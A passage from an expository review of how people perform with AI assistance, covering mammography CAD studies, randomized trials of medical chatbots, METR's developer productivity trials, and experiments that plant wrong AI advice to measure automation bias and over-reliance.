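The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the gain in sensitivity was not. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could not rule out a useful gain. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer detected. The 2003 reading study implied a similar figure once adjusted for prevalence.

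Other studies disagreed about the size of the benefit. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee) reported on a 2008 study that found higher sensitivity with CAD and only a small rise in recalls. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) described a second study by Fenton's team, covering 1.6 million mammograms in seven states. Specificity was again lower with CAD, while sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it.

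Lehman and colleagues addressed the objection that earlier studies had covered outdated film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to use CAD. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. After adjustment for differences between the women, the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a fall of about 7 points to a gain of about 1 point. This is strong evidence against a large benefit if the adjustment worked.

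Lehman and colleagues also studied 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a significant difference. Comparing the same radiologists controls for differences in skill between them, but not for differences between the mammograms they read with and without CAD. The researchers urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

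### Why the early promise faded

One explanation is that the software was weak. In the 2003 reading study, it marked the mammograms of 82% of the women without cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. Newer software can do better. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI-based program made fewer false marks than conventional CAD on 250 mammograms. But weak software can't be the whole explanation, because readers in some early studies found more cancers with software of the same generation as that in the 2003 study.

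Radiologists may also have changed how they read. CAD's instructions required them to examine the mammogram before looking at the marks, but someone who expects help may search less carefully. Lehman and colleagues cite a reading study in which radiologists were less likely to call some visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. This is related to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Alternatively, radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks. Lehman and colleagues also cite a later reading study of digital mammograms, in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. Relying on CAD would lower sensitivity, as in the comparison of the 107 radiologists' own readings with and without it. Ignoring the marks would leave performance unchanged, which fits Lehman and colleagues' main result better.

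The studies of practice have their own weakness because nobody assigned CAD at random. Radiologists may have used it more often for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. Non-Hispanic white women also accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD, compared with 49% of those read without it. In Fenton's study, the facilities that adopted CAD had started with slightly higher specificity than the others, so some decline might have occurred without CAD. But their specificity then fell below that of the facilities that never adopted it, which a return to the average alone would not explain.

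A randomized trial of 31,057 women at three English centres gave a more favourable result. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, found that one reader with CAD detected cancer at virtually the same rate as two readers without it. Since two readers usually find more cancers than one, this suggests that CAD helped a single reader in that setting. The trial did not compare one reader with CAD to one reader without it, which is the usual choice in America.

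CAD probably did not bring American women a gain close to the early estimate of 19.5%, but whether it caused radiologists to miss cancers remains uncertain. A later reading study of digital mammograms also found no benefit, so the problem was not with reading studies in general. The early estimates came from weaker designs, and enriching the test sets with cancers hid how many false alarms would accompany each extra cancer found.

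A large randomized trial in ordinary American practice could have settled the question. In a 2007 editorial quoted in MDedge's *computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*, the radiologist Dr. Hall agreed that larger controlled trials were needed, but warned that new technology might quickly make them obsolete. Sweden's MASAI trial later tested a newer generation of AI in a randomized trial during live screening.

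## Running randomized trials with members of the public and professionals

Randomized user trials can let people converse freely with an AI. They also avoid the main weakness of the studies of CAD in practice, which was the lack of random assignment, but researchers still have to decide what to randomize.

### Randomizing people, tasks or groups

A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot helps its doctors diagnose patients could give it to a random half of them for all their cases. No doctor then works both with and without the chatbot, so what they learn from it can't affect the unaided results. But doctors vary widely in skill, which adds noise, so the trial needs many of them. Doctors without the chatbot may also drop out or quietly use another one.

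The hospital could instead toss a coin for each case to decide whether the doctor works with the chatbot. Every doctor then works both with and without it, so differences in skill largely cancel out, as in a fully crossed reading study. But this design introduces a risk of *carry-over*, where using the AI on one case changes how a doctor handles the next.

A third option is to randomize whole clinics. This stops colleagues in the same clinic from passing the chatbot's advice to people who are meant to work without it. But people in one clinic tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The *design effect* gives the size of the loss:

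**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of people per group, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. With 20 clinics of 50 doctors and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 1,000 doctors then provide about as much information as 290 doctors randomized individually.

| Unit | Threat it removes | Threat it adds |
|---|---|---|
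| People | Carry-over from aided to unaided work | Differences in skill between people; dropout among those denied the AI |
| Tasks within a person | Differences in skill | Carry-over; people choosing which tasks to submit or finish |
| Groups | Colleagues sharing the AI or its advice | Few independent units, which may differ from the start |

Most researchers ignore how people change as they keep using an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with it. They divide the AI's overall effect in two:

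**Overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect**

In an invented example, doctors who have never used an AI get 60% of cases right. The first time they use it, they get 70% right. After a hundred cases they have stopped checking its advice, and they get 64% right. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect is −6, and the overall effect is +4. If each case in a trial were randomly assigned to be read with or without the AI, the measured gain would probably be more than 4 points, because the doctors would use the AI only half the time and would be slower to stop checking its advice.

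Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. If doctors lose skill by relying on the AI, their unaided cases in a task-randomized trial will go worse than they otherwise would, and the AI will look more helpful than it is. To measure all of these effects, they propose that some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This leaves fewer people for estimating the overall effect, so they suggest that small trials consider simply randomizing people.

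### The Oxford trial of medical advice

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

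Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know that answer, had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 answers per group and also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

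| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

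The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's would. None of the chatbot groups did significantly better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action.

### Where the right answers went missing

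Averaged over the three models, the AI alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. When people used the AI, a relevant condition came up in about 69 of 100 conversations, and at most 34 of 100 final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points while people described the problem and the chatbot responded, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer.

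To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of these the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two other users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but suddenness is an important warning sign, so its omission may explain the different advice. The model could also have asked about it.

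The larger loss came afterwards, and it was not all due to users ignoring good advice. The right answer was often among the chatbot's suggestions, but nothing helped users recognize it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

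The scoring rule may also exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong conditions, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage.

These results imply that m in the formula for gross harm, the chance that a person goes wrong where the AI alone would have been right, was at least 64% for naming a condition. For choosing a course of action, which matters more for harm, the gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller, and the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

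The trial found neither net harm nor net benefit in people's decisions about where to go for help. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error for a difference is about 6 points, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Some of the publicity went further than these results. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the trial's lead medical practitioner, Rebecca Payne, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Bean and colleagues tell readers on a web page that they are better off with online searches or their own judgement. People who used those methods were better at naming conditions, but no better at deciding where to go for help.

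### Benchmarks and simulated users

A trial with 1,298 people is slower and more expensive than an automated test, so it matters whether an automated test would have revealed the same failures. Bean and colleagues tried two kinds. The first used 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

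The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated ones. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

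The simulations also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. If they had done so perfectly, human accuracy would have risen by one point for each extra point of simulated accuracy. The estimated increase was between 0.20 and 0.33 of a point for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each estimate rests on only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship is possible, but the margins of error rule out anything close to one for one.

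This is evidence against one way of simulating patients with a 2024 model, and a better simulator might do better. Researchers still use simulated patients to test newer models. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 highest in simulated consultations and found that models were better at interacting with patients than at clinical reasoning or prescribing safely. But in the Oxford study, the problems arose in the interaction. A simulated patient who answers every question clearly may make a chatbot look better at interviewing than it is. *MedPI* (2026) recommends using its simulated consultations to find models' weaknesses, not to endorse any model for clinical use. That seems the right way to use them until someone shows that they predict results with people.

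### How far the Oxford result extends

The main analysis used chi-squared tests, which treat all 600 answers in a group as independent. But each group's answers came from 301 to 343 people, most of whom answered twice. Even if each person's two answers were always both right or both wrong, the standard error would grow by at most 41%. The interval for the control group's advantage would widen from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.34–2.31, so the finding would still hold.

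The small number of scenarios is a more serious problem. All four groups worked on the same ten, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but a chatbot may help with one illness and mislead people about another. Suppose its effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example. With ten scenarios, the measured shortfall of about 14 points would only narrowly exceed the margin of error of about 11 for similar scenarios. A mixed model with random slopes for scenarios would have tested this directly. Bean and colleagues also chose common conditions, whose symptoms many people already know, and a chatbot might help more with rare ones.

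The participants were acting out scenarios, so they felt no pain or fear, and nothing happened to them if they chose wrongly. If a chatbot asked whether the pain got worse after meals, they could answer only if the scenario mentioned it, while a real patient would know. But a real patient may be too frightened or ill to describe the symptoms well. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

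Finally, all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but add that better models may not do better with real users. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, and the second by giving one clear recommendation. Another trial is needed to test whether current models do this well enough.

A much larger trial of the same kind ended in July 2025, but no results appear to have been published. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, Veeva's registry entry for the trial, describes a study by Huazhong University of Science and Technology that enrolled 6,360 people. Participants first guess without help, and then use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The first guess is a useful addition because it lets researchers allow for differences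 in what people already knew.

### Answer format and the AI-alone triage scores

Most evidence on how newer models judge medical urgency comes from tests without users. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots rated only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies as less than emergencies. Of the chatbots' mistakes, 97% overstated the urgency. But the chatbots received each case as a single message, typically about 560 words long, that contained every relevant fact. Many of the Oxford participants left out such facts, and Weilnhammer and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot has to elicit them.

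*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's consumer health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. This figure comes from only 64 of the test's 960 responses, covering four written cases of two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

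Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models in different formats:

| Question | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, without the answer rules | Free text | 35% |
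| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

In every free-text error, graders had classed the answer as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one level too low. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't yet have. When graders have to reduce such an answer to a single letter, they leave out the condition.

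The first version of this replication, from March 2026, drew a stronger conclusion. Using 17 cases of their own, the researchers found that models scored 6.4 points higher when patients wrote naturally and the models answered freely. In the most striking example, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option for an asthma case when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text. The October version added the original test's 60 cases, on which models scored 3.1 points lower with natural messages and free-text answers than in the original format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say natural conversation does not generally improve performance.

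The format can still move a score a long way in either direction. The replication can't show how much of the change came from the advice and how much from the grading, because each format produced new answers. It also didn't test ChatGPT Health, so that product's true error rate remains uncertain. A trial with users avoids part of the problem because nobody has to guess which letter the chatbot meant. The user reads the conditional advice, may or may not check their blood sugar, and then chooses what to do.

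### Trials with physicians and students

Early trials with physicians were also disappointing. In the trial described earlier, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' diagnostic scores by a non-significant 2 points, although GPT-4 did well when the researchers tested it alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a more recent randomized trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI gave either the first opinion or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI again did not prove better than the AI alone.

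The study of treatment plans by 101 US physicians also found that physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but worse than the leading models alone. So physicians now seem to benefit from AI more reliably than in the first trials. It's hard to say how much of this is due to better models, since the tasks and ways of working changed too. *AI Consilium* also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians without them, though results varied widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

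Some people with less training gain a great deal from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomized 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

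This is almost the opposite of the Oxford result. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, which may be why they lost so little of what the model offered. The rarity of the disease probably also increased the gain, because the control group was very unlikely to think of it. But the trial used only a handful of cases, and different ones could have produced a much smaller gain.

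### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, randomized tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The procedure was:

1. The developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix.
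2. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and reported how long it took.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip was important. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which AI can increase by making code longer or splitting one job into several. Here the work was fixed in advance, and the outcome was the change in the time it took:

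**Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1**

AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well. More generally, the gap between belief and measurement suggests that researchers can't find out whether an AI helps its users by asking them.

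In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time tasks took by −18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI now saved time, but both intervals include a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

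Some developers refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have been one reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps 30 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 14%.

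That figure is still correct for the 70 tasks the developer submitted. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a more serious problem, because the two sets of tasks are then no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI will look too short. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

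METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated an overall speedup of 6%, which rose to about 20% under assumptions the analyst deliberately chose to favour large effects. The reanalysis is best read as showing how much the estimate depends on uncollected data.

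METR is considering several changes. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would also make it less likely that they choose which tasks to include based on whether they can use AI. However, it would need more people, and even fewer might volunteer if they risked having to do all their work without AI. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to accept working without it.

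### Keeping the control group off AI

A ban on AI also has to work. *Contamination* is use of the AI, or of a similar one, by people assigned to work without it. If using AI has the same average effect in both groups, then:

**Measured difference = effect of use × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)**

Suppose that using a chatbot raises the rate of wrong decisions by 10 points. If 90% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group use a similar one, the trial will measure an increase of only 6 points. Such contamination can hide harm as easily as benefit, and it makes a noninferiority test easier to pass.

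The Oxford trial was lucky to run in late 2024, when its control group reported relying much less on language models than the chatbot users did, and AI summaries in search engines were still in limited use. If a trial today told its control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, many would use a chatbot. The trial would then compare one chatbot with a mixture of others, which is a reasonable but different question.

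Researchers who want a control group without AI have to enforce the ban. Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check whether developers followed the rules, although they still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Supervised sessions on locked-down computers are stricter but further from how people normally work. Researchers should report how many people in each group used AI and compare the groups as originally assigned. Moving control participants who used AI into the AI group would undo the randomization, because the people who break the ban are probably those who expect the most from AI.

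Strict enforcement makes METR's other problem worse, because the people who rely most on AI are the least willing to give it up. One solution is to give everyone an AI and randomize which version they get. More people will agree to that, but the trial then can't compare people who have AI with people who don't.

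## Measuring who catches the AI's mistakes, and applying the result to other users

Comparing people with and without an AI gives an average that mixes the cases where the AI helped with those where it misled them. To predict harm, researchers also need to know how often users accept the AI's errors, which is the quantity a in the formula for gross harm. Waiting for the AI to make mistakes is slow, because an AI that errs 5% of the time gives only 50 wrong answers in 1,000. It also probably errs most often on hard cases, which people might have got wrong anyway.

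### Planting wrong advice

Researchers can instead plant errors at a rate they choose:

1. They take cases with a known answer and prepare right and wrong advice for each. The wrong advice should resemble mistakes the AI really makes, since an absurd suggestion is too easy to catch.
2. For each user, they randomly decide which cases come with right advice, wrong advice or none.
3. They compare users' accuracy under the three conditions.
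4. Afterwards they tell users which advice was wrong, so that nobody leaves believing it.

The cases without advice matter because people make some of the AI's mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians couldn't see its wrong suggestion, they still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). Blaming the AI for all 29 errors would greatly exaggerate its influence, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

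### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

If users answer before and after they see the advice, researchers can classify each case in which the advice contradicts a right answer or corrects a wrong one:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
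| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

This gives two rates:

**Over-reliance rate = right answers lost after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice**

**Under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice**

Some papers report the opposite of each rate, called relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both measures to Schemmer and colleagues (2023). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a case can't show whether the user relied on the AI if the user's first answer already agreed with it.

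An older definition counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Suppose users see wrong advice on 100 cases. Their first answers are right on 70 cases, and they change 21 of those to wrong answers. Their other 30 answers start wrong and stay wrong. The over-reliance rate is 30% by the definition above (21 of 70) but 51% by the older one (51 of 100). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older approach, ten used the newer one and two used a third. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking which definition each one used.

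*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports enough detail to estimate an over-reliance rate of about 30% and an under-reliance rate of at most 16%. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. Because the AI was usually right in those 499, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed only 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's original right answer, so following the AI can't explain the change. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, which is another reason to include cases without AI advice.

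How often users follow the AI does not show how well they tell good advice from bad. In the same study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30. The professors were more sceptical, but there is no sign in these small samples that they were better at choosing what to reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a formal way to estimate separately how much users lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad.

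Questionnaires about trust cannot replace measuring behaviour. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, they reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

Asking for a first answer can change behaviour too, because someone who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it. Most people don't write down an answer before asking a chatbot, so for such products it is better to compare accuracy between cases with wrong advice and cases with no advice. If accuracy falls from 70% with no advice to 49% with wrong advice, wrong advice has reduced users' right answers by a net 30%, the same figure as in the example above.

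### Why the rate of planted errors matters

Planting many errors gives more data on whether users catch them, but it can change how much users trust the AI. A doctor who spots two bad suggestions among the first six will probably check the rest carefully, and may catch errors that she would have accepted from a product that is wrong once in fifty cases. The study would then understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance. But if users can't recognize the errors, a high error rate may not make them more careful.

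A study with a realistic rate of wrong advice needs many more readers. If each reader judges 40 cases and 30% of the advice is wrong, 25 readers provide 300 responses to wrong advice. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, it takes 375 readers to provide the same number.

One compromise is to plant several errors but separately analyse each user's response to the first, before any error has damaged their trust. Another is to randomly assign users to different error rates, such as 5%, 15% and 30%, and check whether they accept wrong advice less often as the rate rises. Whatever the rate, researchers should report users' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because the overall average depends on the error rate the researchers chose.

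### Three experiments on wrong advice and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

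| Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. The differences in accuracy between right and wrong advice include both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have been correct 50% of the time on their own, right advice added about 30 points and wrong advice took away about 30. We can't tell from this comparison how the 60 points actually divide.

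*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, both with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one person who was unusually ready or reluctant to trust the AI could have changed the pattern.

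Wrong advice from a language model can also mislead physicians with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

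Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average covers all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect in the altered cases on those who did may have been about 40 points. Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice. It doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no AI, or whether they would have been more vulnerable without the course.

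### Does experience predict who gains from AI?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gave 227 radiologists an AI's estimates of the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The estimates were the AI's natural output, with no planted errors. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

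The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its output, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the output made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when its estimate was in the middle range. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

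To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two sources of information:

**Log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own judgement**

They call it *automation neglect* when b is smaller than d, which means the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. The model that best fitted the data included automation neglect and a second mistake, treating the AI's evidence as independent of what the radiologist had already seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's output were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 4, raising the chance to 50%. But if the AI is mostly reacting to the same shadow, multiplying by 4 counts the shadow twice. The right multiplier might be 1.5, which gives 27%.

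This can be consistent with the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed the AI too readily, because someone who moves part of the way towards every suggestion will underuse right advice and also do worse when the advice is wrong. The experiments also differed in what they showed readers. A reader can easily move part of the way towards a probability of 40%, but is more likely to simply accept or reject a suggested BI-RADS category.

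Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists to find out who gained from the AI. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference standard, on a scale from 0 to 100. The half who responded best to the AI improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which half a radiologist would be in. Radiologists who did badly without the AI didn't reliably gain more from it.

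The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points when the AI's error was below 20 points, but got worse by 17 points in the rare cases where it was above 80.

The two papers use the same experimental data, as Agarwal and colleagues note, so they don't independently confirm each other. Yu and colleagues could also have missed a modest difference between groups with different experience, because their estimate for each group had a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

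The analysis by Yu and colleagues reveals a bias that may have affected other studies. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases will probably do better on the same cases the next time, even if the AI doesn't help, so weak readers will seem to gain most. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between unaided skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they used different cases for each.

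Other evidence is just as divided. The review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance* found some studies in which less experienced physicians benefited most and others in which more experienced ones did. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested the diagnosis of ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. Medical students followed its wrong advice most often, and the least experienced physicians came next. Yet the AI's overall impact was equally large for the least and most experienced physicians. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases but left advanced residents' accuracy unchanged.

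| Study | What it measured | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong against right advice | All suffered, the very experienced least |
| Aneurysm study | False alarms against no AI | Wrong advice swayed the inexperienced but not the very experienced |
| Breast-imaging residents | Misleading against accurate estimates | Early-stage residents suffered, advanced ones did not |
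| Ear-infection study | Overall impact, and response to wrong advice | Less experienced physicians followed wrong advice more, but the least and most experienced gained equally |
| Yu and colleagues | Overall benefit | Experience did not predict it |

Most of the conflict disappears once the response to wrong advice is separated from the overall benefit. Novices have more to gain when the AI is right and more to lose when it is wrong, a pattern that *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* also draws from earlier studies. Which group gains more overall then depends on how often the AI errs, as in this invented example:

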